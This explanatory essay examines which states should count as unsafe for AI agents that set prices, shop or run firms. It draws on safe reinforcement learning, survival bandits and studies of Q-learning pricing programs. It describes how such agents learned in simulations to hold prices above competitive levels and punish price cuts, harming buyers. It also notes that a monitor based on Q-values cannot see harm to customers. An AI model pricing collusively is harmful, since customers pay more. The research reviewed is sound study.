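# What counts as an unsafe state for AI agents in markets and firms

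## States, failures and third parties

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain situations, or to enter them only rarely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, self-driving cars and healthcare among the promising applications. In those fields, people mostly agree on what to avoid, such as a crash or a death.

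Agents now also set prices, order stock and go shopping, and it is much less clear which states are unsafe for them. The usual choice is bankruptcy, the disaster a firm's owner would think of first. But pricing programs in simulated markets have learned to keep prices high while every firm did well, so an agent can stay far from bankruptcy and still leave its customers worse off. This leaves open which other states, if any, such an agent must avoid.

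### A shop as a decision process

Suppose an agent runs an online shop that sells one model of kettle. Each morning it reads the cash balance, the number of kettles in stock, the incoming deliveries and the prices that rival shops posted the day before. Together these make up the state, which is a description of the agent's situation at one moment with enough information to predict what each action will lead to. If today's sales also depend on whether the shop ran a discount last week, the state must include that too. Otherwise, two mornings can look the same to the agent even though the same action would lead to different results.

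An action is what the agent does next, such as setting the price at 34 dollars or ordering 200 more kettles. The shop then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because nobody knows exactly how many people will buy. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A shop owner would probably choose the day's profit as the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. A crude policy would be to order 200 kettles when stock falls below 50 and otherwise match the cheapest rival's price.

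Training is a search for the policy with the largest expected total reward. The total usually includes a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. At 0.99 per day, a dollar of profit 100 days away counts for about 37 cents. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. These terms also fit agents that never learned to run a shop by trial and error, such as those that run on a language model, because they also face situations and choose actions whose results somebody values.

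### Failures and dead ends

In a failure state, the damage the designer wants to prevent has already happened. For a car, this is a collision. For the kettle shop, it might be running out of cash and having to stop trading.

Researchers call a state a dead end if failure is already unavoidable, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Suppose that on Monday the shop has 4,000 dollars in cash and 100 kettles, owes 12,000 dollars on Friday, and can't get new stock before then. Nobody will pay more than 50 dollars for a kettle, so the shop can raise at most 5,000 dollars from selling them, which leaves it 3,000 short. No bill is overdue on Monday, but every policy ends in default unless a lender steps in. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, studied dead ends in intensive care, where the patient will die whatever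 treatments follow. They found such states in clinical data on patients with sepsis.

The definition covers all policies, including ones the agent has not learned, and this is easy to get wrong in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, give the example of a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that the roads are dangerous, when the fault is in the driving. A clumsy shop agent that goes broke whenever stock runs low would similarly conclude that low stock is dangerous. They train a separate recovery policy solely for safety and judge each state by how well that policy would do from there. The agent receives a penalty of 1 on entering a failure state, which also ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total penalty from a given state is then the probability of ending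 in failure. In a world without chance, a perfect recovery policy has an expected penalty of zero from every safe state and a positive one from every dead end, so a threshold can separate the two.

If a surprise order or a forgiving landlord could still have saved the kettle shop, its state on Monday was not strictly a dead end. Chance plays a large part in commerce, so a more useful measure for an economic agent is probably the risk of failure under the best available policy, with a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Fatemi and colleagues use a similar graded rule for medical treatments, under which a policy should avoid a treatment more strongly the more likely it is to lead to a dead end.

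Definitions of "unsafe state" vary in breadth. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for monitoring agents as they run, defines it as a state that violates at least one defined safety requirement, such as a collision. This is close to a failure state. Zhang and colleagues also include dead ends, the states from which failure can no longer be prevented. The wider sense is more useful for markets, so here an unsafe state is any state that an agent must avoid under a safety requirement, either because damage has occurred there or because nobody can prevent it any longer. An agent that planned perfectly over a long enough period could rely on a list of failure states alone, since every dead end leads to one. Real agents learn from limited experience and over limited periods, so they can miss later failures, such as a default on Friday when the owner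 stops measuring results on Thursday.

### The constraint and its list

The standard way to write the requirement, as Wachi and colleagues set it out, is to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on visits to a set of unsafe states:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^{t}\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in U)\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $r_t$ are the state and reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $U$ is the unsafe set. Rewards and visits to $U$ have separate discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The second sum adds up the probabilities of being in $U$ at each step, so it is the expected number of visits, discounted if $\beta$ is below 1. The threshold $d$ is the largest expected count the designer will accept. Discounting makes later visits count less, which a designer might not intend. With $\beta$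 at 0.95 per day, a breach on day 30 weighs about a fifth as much as one on day 0.

Policies with the same expected count of days in the unsafe set can also differ greatly in how likely they are to enter it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that one policy for the shop has a 1 per cent chance of entering the set and stays for 50 days if it does, while another has a 50 per cent chance of entering and leaves after one day. Both have an expected count of 0.5. A variant of the constraint distinguishes them by limiting the probability of ever entering the set, which is 0.01 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. This probability can never exceed the undiscounted expected count, so limiting the count also limits the probability, but sometimes too strictly. A limit of 0.1 on the count would reject the first policy, even though its probability of entering the set is only 0.01.

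For a crash or a bankruptcy that ends the run, it hardly matters whether the limit is on the probability of ever entering the unsafe state or on the expected number of visits. There can be at most one visit, so the two quantities are equal without discounting. The choice matters when harm continues. Under a limit on the probability of ever overcharging, a shop that overcharges its customers every day for a year counts the same as one that does so for a single day.

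The designer must decide which states go into $U$ and supply the set as an input, along with the threshold and the discount factor. Each of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare takes as given either an unsafe set or a cost function that scores states and actions. The definition that Zolfagharian and colleagues use also depends on an earlier choice, since someone must define a requirement before a state can violate it.

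This gap is tolerable for a robot, because a fall or a collision is visible and plainly bad, and the engineer, the owner and a bystander would all put it on the list. Even for a robot, the list is hard to complete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early agenda for the field, describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who foresees this can penalise breaking the vase, but there may be too many other things the robot could damage to name them all. An objective that covers only one task effectively gives no weight to anything else, so the agent may do serious damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

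In a shop, the owner usually writes the list of unsafe states. An owner who lists only the states that hurt the business will include bankruptcy, which costs the owner money, but leave out high prices, which bring money in.

### Same cash, different customers

Suppose the shop pays 20 dollars for each kettle and that, at a price of $p$ dollars, $250-5p$ people buy one each day. At 30 dollars it sells 100 kettles and makes a profit of 1,000 dollars. At 40 dollars it sells 50 and makes the same profit. The day ends with the same cash balance at either price, so an agent that cares only about profit has no reason to prefer one over the other.

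Customers lose when the shop's price rises from 30 to 40 dollars, even though the shop's balance stays the same. Economists measure customers' gain by consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. At 30 dollars, the 100 buyers' limits are spread evenly from 30 to 50 dollars, so they gain 10 dollars each on average, or 1,000 dollars in all. At 40 dollars, half as many people buy and they gain 5 dollars each on average, so the total falls by three quarters to 250 dollars.

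The agent can see that it charged different prices on the two days, but it cannot see the surplus, because a sale does not reveal how much more the buyer would have paid. Fifty buyers who paid 40 dollars each might have gained a total of 250 dollars or 2,500 dollars. The accounts also omit people who left without buying, some of whom found a similar kettle elsewhere while others went without.

The unsafe set is a set of states, so if the state description treats two situations as the same state, the constraint can't permit one and forbid the other. A description can be good enough to predict profit and still omit what happened to buyers, because a loss suffered by a customer who never returns doesn't affect tomorrow's cash.

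A monitor that watches the agent from outside can run into the same trouble. Zolfagharian and colleagues built one that uses Q-values, the agent's estimates of the total reward each action will bring. It groups states whose Q-values are nearly equal, on the assumption that the agent perceives them as identical. On three standard test problems, it accurately predicted safety violations about halfway through a run. But if the agent ran a shop and its reward were profit, the monitor would group states with equal prospects of profit and could not tell them apart, whatever had happened to the customers.

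### Who is affected

The people around the agent fall into five groups. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, in this case the shop's owner. Counterparties deal directly with the shop. They are the customers who buy kettles and the wholesaler that supplies them. Rivals sell to the same customers. Workers pack the boxes. Bystanders, such as neighbours beside the warehouse road, have no dealings with the shop. The agent is a program, so its "ruin" means the ruin of the firm whose money it handles.

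Here, "third party" means anyone affected who is neither the agent nor its principal. Lawyers generally use the term more narrowly, for someone outside a contract, so a person who buys a kettle is a party to the sale and not a third party. The broader definition is used because when the reward is the principal's profit, the interests of everyone else, customers and neighbours alike, count only so far as they affect that profit. The narrower one would also exclude customers, whom high prices hurt most directly.

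Economists use a related term, externality, for a decision's effect on people whose interests the decision-maker has no incentive to count. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and they point out that a side effect everyone likes is no problem. The broad usage also covers real losses that few people would want an agent to avoid causing, such as the sales a rival loses because the kettle shop became cheaper. Which losses amount to harm is therefore a separate question.

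The roles are reversed when an agent buys on a user's behalf, and such agents are now on sale to the public. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI had given subscribers paying 20 dollars a month access to Dots, assistants that can make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta launched a competing agent, Muse, in September, which negotiates and pays with the user's card, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

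For these agents, the user is the principal and the seller is a third party. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) includes the example of a user who credited Muse with negotiating a lower internet bill. The internet provider presumably lost what the user saved. Counterparties can also respond to agents. ABC News reported that Amazon denied Muse access to its website.

### Five candidates for the list

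There are five main candidates for what should make a state unsafe for an economic agent:

- The agent's ruin. The firm's cash falls to the level at which it must stop trading. The agent can read this from its own accounts.
- A collusive price. Firms hold prices above the competitive level, the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round given what its rivals charge. In the economist's sense of collusion, they do it by rewarding one another for keeping prices high and punishing cuts.
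- A loss to others. Some third party ends up worse off than in a comparison situation, the baseline, which somebody has to choose.
- The failure of a whole market. Trading breaks down for everyone, possibly through the combined effect of many agents, each of which looked safe when taken alone.
- A breach of law. The agent does something that a statute or a court forbids, whether or not anyone can point to a loss.

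## Learning algorithms that keep prices high

Pricing programs can learn to overcharge without anyone telling them to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had pairs of programs compete in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each program's only goal was its own profit, and the two could not exchange messages. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

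### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. The estimates sit in a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. They start as rough guesses, and after each round the agent corrects one of them:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q_t(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

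Here $s_t$ is the state the agent was in, $a_t$ is the price it chose and $r_t$ is the profit it earned. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new estimate moves from the old one. The square bracket holds the new evidence, which is the profit just earned plus the value of the new state, $s_{t+1}$, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The value of the new state is the best entry in its row.

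Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the agent's estimate for charging a certain price in a certain state is 6.00. It charges that price, earns 0.32, and reaches a state whose highest estimate is 6.10. The bracketed term is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.115, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.115, or about 6.02. If the agent kept earning 0.32 every round, the estimate would gradually approach 0.32 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.4, the discounted value of earning that profit forever.

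The last term lets the agent account for its rival's reactions without a model of how rivals behave. If a price cut earns a good profit today but tends to lead to a state where every entry is low, the agent's estimate for cutting the price falls.

An agent that always chose the price that looked best would never learn how well other prices do, so it sometimes picks one at random. In these experiments, the probability of a random choice in round $t$ was $e^{-\beta t}$, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. With $\beta$ at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value in the main setting, about 14 per cent of choices are random after 500,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million.

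A single Q-learner in a world with fixed rules is guaranteed to find the best policy under certain conditions. Two Q-learners have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's world and keeps changing. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to see what the agents learn.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

In the simulated market, two firms each sell one product that costs 1 to make. Every shopper buys from one firm or from neither, and firm $i$'s share of shoppers follows a formula that economists call logit demand:

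$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(2-p_2)/\mu}+1},\qquad \mu=\tfrac14$$

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the choice to buy nothing. The number $\mu$ measures how much shoppers' tastes differ. If it were close to zero, almost everyone would buy from the cheaper firm. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes this market as the standard benchmark for research on algorithmic collusion.

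The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the two firms' joint profit is about 1.93. Each program could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous round, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They ended a session when both firms' best prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point. At the middle of the parameter grid, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

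They measured the result by the profit gain, $\Delta$, which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the joint monopoly profit. The average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole grid and was 0.85 in the main setting. The two firms settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, prices ended up unequal or moved in a cycle.

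To check whether high prices were a mistake that each firm would correct if it knew better, the researchers held one firm's final policy fixed and worked out the other's best response. In about half the sessions of the main setting, each firm was already playing a best response to the other in the states they visited. By the researchers' measure, the average shortfall across all sessions was 0.2 per cent of the attainable payoff.

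The effect weakened with more competitors but did not vanish. The profit gain was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The gain was 0.80 when demand varied a little at random, 0.70 when demand varied more, and just below 0.60 when one firm entered and left the market at random.

### After a price cut

To test why neither firm undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs carry on as they had learned. If both had settled at 1.78, the other firm would typically respond by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, and the firm that had made the first cut would price just above that. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

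The demand formula shows why the cut is unprofitable. At a price of 1.78, each firm earns 0.323 per round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. In the next round both charge about 1.54 and earn about 0.250 each, which is 0.073 less than they earned at 1.78, and profits stay below that earlier level until prices recover. The forced cut left the firm worse off overall in more than 95 per cent of cases.

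Economists call this response punishment because of its effect on profit, and the word does not imply intent. If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when the agents cannot punish or when future losses hardly matter to them, and prices did fall in both cases. The profit gain dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16 as the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35. Agents with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. Part of these small gains arises because the price list omits the exact competitive price. Two firms that rounded up to the next price on the list would score about 0.12.

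Unexpectedly, when the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain started rising again slightly as the agents became even more short-sighted. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also changes how fast new information replaces old, which can disrupt learning.

### Who pays

The buyers' loss follows from the same demand formula. What comes next is a derived illustration, not a result that the researchers reported, and it assumes that both firms charge the same constant price. Under logit demand, the average shopper's consumer surplus at a price of $p$ is

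$$CS=\mu\,\ln\!\left(1+2e^{(2-p)/\mu}\right)$$

The surplus is in the same money units as the price. Profits below are also per shopper and per round.

| | Competitive | Profit gain of 0.85 | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| Shoppers who buy | 94% | 84% | 73% |
| Profit of each firm | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.337 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.452 | 0.327 |

A profit gain of 0.85 means a price about 20 per cent above the competitive price, which raises each firm's profit by 44 per cent and reduces consumer surplus by 37 per cent. Buyers lose 0.263 per shopper, and the two firms together gain 0.195. Nobody gains the remaining quarter or so of the buyers' loss, because some shoppers who would have bought at the competitive price now do not buy.

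If one unit of money is $20, the cost of a kettle in the earlier example, the price rises from about $29.50 to $35.30. The average shopper, including those who buy nothing, is $5.27 worse off each round.

### Taking turns and hidden prices

The programs in this experiment set their prices simultaneously, which real shops rarely do. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two programs take turns instead. Their firms sold identical goods, so all buyers went to the cheaper one, and each program based its price only on its rival's current price. With seven possible prices and 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with both firms above the competitive benchmark and neither able to do better against the other. In 241 of those runs, they reached the monopoly price.

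With 25 possible prices, the runs hardly ever reached such a stable pair, and prices moved in cycles instead. The firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them, always the same one, raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Although the agents failed to find best responses, average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so buyers paid more than they would have under competition.

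Unpredictable timing of price updates seems to help buyers. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that Q-learners collude less when noise disturbs the timing of their updates, and more when a program can see and react to its rival's latest price. It concludes that worry about collusion may be exaggerated in markets where firms cannot easily see or react to a rival's latest price.

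Hiding the rival's actions does not remove the problem, however. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) had firms choose quantities and see only the market price, which also moved with random demand. A low price could mean that the rival had sold more or that demand was weak. The programs learned to respond to both with a price war that faded after a while, and they still earned well above the competitive profit. They earned less when the price revealed the rival's behaviour less clearly. Theoretical evidence on random demand is fairly scarce, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) points out that most models assume demand has no random part.

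### How long it takes

A shop that changed its price every hour would need about 97 years to complete 850,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed in *Artificial Collusion* that the delay comes from the learning method itself. They limited the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could list every possible strategy.

While a rival sets prices mostly at random, it cannot reward or punish the other agent's choices, so the best reply is the low price. One strategy that can sustain high prices keeps the high price if both firms charged it, switches to the low price if only one did, and tries the high price again after both charged the low one. Two agents can settle on this strategy only once less than about 29 per cent of their choices are random, which took 12,308 rounds in these runs. Even then, both agents had to try the high price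 at about the same time, by chance, often enough to change their estimates.

They also question whether a firm would want such a program. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after round 165 add less than 0.1 per cent to the discounted total, so high profits after several hundred thousand rounds are worth almost nothing to the firm. That is good reason to doubt that a firm with those preferences would choose Q-learning for its collusive profits. The harm to buyers is no smaller, however, because a buyer in round 900,000 still pays the full high price.

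Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also treats Q-learning as too slow to be practical for learning in a live market. But training in advance helps only if what the program learns carries over to a new opponent. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched programs that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Recovering most of that loss still took tens of thousands of rounds, though this was less than a tenth of the original learning time.

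Newer methods reach high prices in fewer rounds. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested more advanced agents in the same market. These agents use neural networks, so each experience also changes their estimates for similar prices, and they can choose any price in the range. They reached prices above the competitive level in about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years at one round per hour.

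The speed came with lower profits for the firms, whose mean profit gain over 100 runs was only about 0.30. By den Boer and colleagues' figures, two firms that drew prices at random from the original list would earn 0.280 each, a gain of about 0.50, because most prices on the list are above the competitive one. Frick also found that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests. This is weak evidence of learned punishment, since the figure was already 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive.

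### Matched settings

The two agents in these experiments usually have the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule. Real competitors would have no reason to match so closely. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, fixed one agent's exploration schedule and varied the other's. The agent that explored for longer did better, because it could exploit a rival that had stopped learning. It became hard for both firms to earn more than the competitive profit.

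They then built a more flexible agent that learns from both old and recent data, and it quickly restored high prices against a rival with a fixed policy. But in the version meant to raise both firms' profits, the researchers included the rival's market share in the agent's reward. That is close to asking for cooperation, so the result is weaker evidence of what agents do when told only to maximise their own profit.

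The list of prices also affects the profit gain. Den Boer and colleagues object that a list made up mostly of prices above the competitive level builds in some of the early profit. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 0.60. With a finer list of 100 prices, they still found a gain of 0.70.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), a later replication, found a much steeper fall. Its index measures where the price, rather than the profit, lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. The average went from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every run after two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until behaviour was stable, which probably explains part of the difference. Prices were above the competitive level in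 both studies, but how far above depends on choices a firm's engineers would make.

### Punishment or poor learning

The most serious dispute is whether prices stay high because the agents have learned to deter each other from undercutting or because they have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues themselves raise this doubt about earlier work. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners restricted their output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions under which punishment cannot work.

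Den Boer and colleagues found that learning often failed in their two-price market. About 43 per cent of runs ended on a pair of strategies with rewards and punishments that were best responses to each other, while another 53 per cent ended on pairs that were not best responses. Yet both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from a stable system of punishment.

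They also showed that the price pattern after a forced cut can be misleading. If two firms both charge the high price and firm A cuts, both may go low for a round and then return, with A losing money overall. This looks like successful deterrence. But if A never reacts when B cuts, B could earn more by undercutting A in every round, and doesn't only because it hasn't learned to. A test that forced only A to cut would miss this.

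Other critics point to how the agents gather information. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggest that too little exploration is one cause of seemingly collusive prices. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning rule so that the agent also worked out what its other prices would have earned each round, prices fell to the competitive level. This requires considerable knowledge of demand, which a real firm may not have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that the fall in prices was found with short-sighted agents, which have no reason to punish rivals.

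The replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the original market and found an average price index of 0.67. A profit gain of 0.85 at equal prices corresponds to an index of about 0.65, so the high prices replicate closely. The response to a price cut also replicates, and a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

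They then switched learning off and searched for each agent's most profitable plan against its actual partner, including plans that keep undercutting for many rounds. On average, that plan would have earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent did. Both agents were already doing the best they could in only one pair, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported mutual best responses in half their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier measure captured only single-step improvements, which would explain the difference, but this is their reading of the procedure. In five pairs trained for longer, until stable as in the original study, the best plan would still have earned 10.4 per cent more on average.

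A forced price rise set off the same drop and recovery as a forced cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Grondin and colleagues saw this too. This is odd if the agents are deterring price cuts, since a firm that raises its price gives its rival more customers. In nine out of ten pairs, the two policies returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had noticed this in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the agents restart cooperation. They also argued that agents simply drifting back to their usual prices would not answer a small cut with a larger one, as theirs did. But the equally sharp response to a price rise suggests that the agents are reacting to any unfamiliar state, not specifically to a rival's price cut.

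The evidence that agents keep prices high is stronger than the evidence that they do so by deterring price cuts. The agents do make a simple one-round cut unprofitable, but they don't try other plans that would earn them more. Economists disagree about whether prices kept up in this way count as collusion. Buyers lose the same amount either way, because their surplus depends on the price, not on what keeps it high. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had trained with different partners and kept learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Changing the pairings might therefore protect buyers until the agents learn again.

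### German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market is a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations between 2016 and 2019. They had no list of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from changes in how each station set its prices. According to the 2020 revision of Klein's paper, margins rose by 28 per cent on average when two competing stations had both adopted the software. A margin is the price less the cost, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise by a little over 2 cents. Frick reports that margins did not change significantly when only one of the competitors adopted the software.

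This pattern fits the simulations in two ways. Better software should help a station whether or not its rival has it, so an effect that appears only when both stations use it suggests that the programs' interaction matters. The rise was also gradual, as it would be if the programs were learning.

The timing fits less well. Margins took about two years to rise, and stations changed their prices about once an hour, or roughly 17,500 times over that period. Frick's agents needed 50,000 rounds, and the original Q-learners needed far more. The stations' software may have learned faster or been trained beforehand, or something other than learned punishment may have raised the margins. Grondin and colleagues point out that such studies cannot separate the effect of a better demand model from that of a collusive strategy, because a firm may adopt both at once. The study is good evidence that drivers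 paid more where competing stations both used the software, but it provides much weaker evidence of the cause.

### No firm in trouble

None of the agents in the simulated logit market came near a failure state of its own. The lowest price on the original list is 1.43 and the cost is 1, so every sale makes money. Even in its worst possible round, charging the highest price while its rival charged the lowest, a firm earned 0.091. In the price war after a cut from 1.78, each firm still earned about 0.250, more than the 0.223 it would earn under ordinary competition.

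This is partly a result of the model's design. The model has no rent or wages, and the state records prices but no cash balance, so a firm cannot run out of money. High prices hurt buyers, but they would move a firm further from ruin even if the model included such costs. If each firm had to pay 0.200 per round, it would keep 0.023 at the competitive price and 0.120 at a profit gain of 0.85.

The danger to the firm comes during training. Grondin and colleagues warn that the losses from free experimentation would bankrupt many real firms or get their managers fired. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms choosing prices at random from a list centred on the competitive price would each earn about 0.172, which would not cover fixed costs of 0.200. A rule against ruining the firm could therefore stop an agent from experimenting too wildly, but it would not restrain the agent once prices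 were high and profits were good.

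## Bankruptcy as the unsafe state

Researchers who apply safe reinforcement learning to money usually want to prevent bankruptcy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside a spacecraft that crashes on landing and a robot that falls over. The comparison is natural because a firm that runs out of cash has to stop trading. But almost nobody gains from a crash, whereas a firm may avoid bankruptcy by overcharging its customers.

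### Costs, caps and penalties

In the version that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, the agent incurs a cost of 1 when its wealth crosses the bankruptcy line and 0 at every other step. As with any failure that ends the run, the expected total cost is then the probability of ruin. The designer chooses a cap, $\delta$, and looks for the most profitable policy that respects it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{ruin})\le\delta$$

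Discounting later bankruptcies would weaken the cap. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a bankruptcy on day 300 has a weight of 0.049, so a firm certain to fail that day would stay under a 5 per cent cap.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed this approach for general control problems and explained why they kept failure out of the reward. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and its reward is the plant's yield. A designer could subtract a large number for an explosion, but that would put the explosion on the same scale as the yield, which they considered inappropriate when lives are at stake. The designer also wouldn't know how likely an explosion was under the policy the agent learned. With a cap, the designer sets the acceptable probability of an explosion directly.

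They also distinguish the risk of bankruptcy from the variability of returns, which is what much of finance means by "risk". A shop that loses exactly 10 dollars every day has no variance in its profit but is certain to fail.

Designers who still prefer a single objective can subtract a penalty, $\lambda$, from the expected gain if the firm is ruined. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, used this form and noted that it would be equivalent to a cap if the agent knew the odds. They simulated agents that started with a budget of 0.5 and chose among eight gambles with unknown odds for up to 500 rounds. A standard learning rule that ignored ruin survived to the end in 19.5 per cent of 1,000 runs and finished with an average budget of 0.81. Their own rule, with $\lambda$ at 100, survived in 73.6 per cent of runs and finished with an average of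 1.84.

Avoiding ruin also makes money up to a point, because a bankrupt agent earns nothing more. When Veroutis and Godin raised the penalty to 1,000, survival rose only to 74.6 per cent and the average budget fell to 1.74. That drop is small enough to be partly chance, but at some point more safety must mean less profit.

### The first choice in a survival bandit

The gambles in that simulation are an example of a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Its regret is how far its expected earnings fall short of those from the best policy. In the ordinary problem, good methods keep regret growing only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This growth is sublinear, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

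In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied the version in which play stops once the budget is gone. They proved that no policy achieves sublinear regret on every problem of this kind, because a poor choice in the first round changes the odds of ruin by a fixed amount, and a ruined agent loses all the remaining rounds.

Suppose a shop has 3,000 dollars and must choose each week between two suppliers. Every week it either gains or loses 1,000 dollars. It gains in 60 per cent of weeks with supplier A and in 50 per cent with supplier B, but the agent doesn't know which supplier is the better one. For an option that wins one unit with probability $p$, above one half, and otherwise loses one, the chance of ever losing $B$ units is

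$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{B}$$

A shop that used A from the start would therefore face a ruin risk of $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or 29.6 per cent. If the agent instead tosses a coin in the first week and then, by luck, uses A for ever, its chance of gaining in that first week is 55 per cent rather than 60. A gain leaves it with 4,000 dollars and a ruin risk of 19.8 per cent, while a loss leaves it with 2,000 dollars and a risk of 44.4 per cent. The overall risk is 30.9 per cent.

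The extra 1.2 percentage points of bankruptcy risk come from one decision, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can remove them. A shop that survives earns 200 dollars a week on average, so the extra risk costs about 2.50 dollars for every week in the planning horizon. The regret therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, from 2,500 dollars over 1,000 weeks to 25,000 over 10,000 weeks.

An agent that always began with supplier A would do perfectly here and badly if the suppliers swapped places. The general proof uses the same idea. With $K$ options, every policy has some option that it tries first with probability at most $1/K$, and its regret is linear on problems where that option is best.

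There are exceptions. If one option never loses money and the starting budget is large enough, the agent can drop each option at its first loss until it finds the safe one. If the budget is too large to run out within the horizon, the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem.

Since no policy is best on every problem, Riou and colleagues look for one that no rival can beat on some problems without doing worse on others. Their method divides the starting budget among the options and, at first, drops any option that has lost its share. As the total budget grows, the agent gets a larger allowance for experiments. This suggests that a limit on ruin restricts a pricing agent most at the start, when it has little cash and knows little about demand.

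### Present utility against survival

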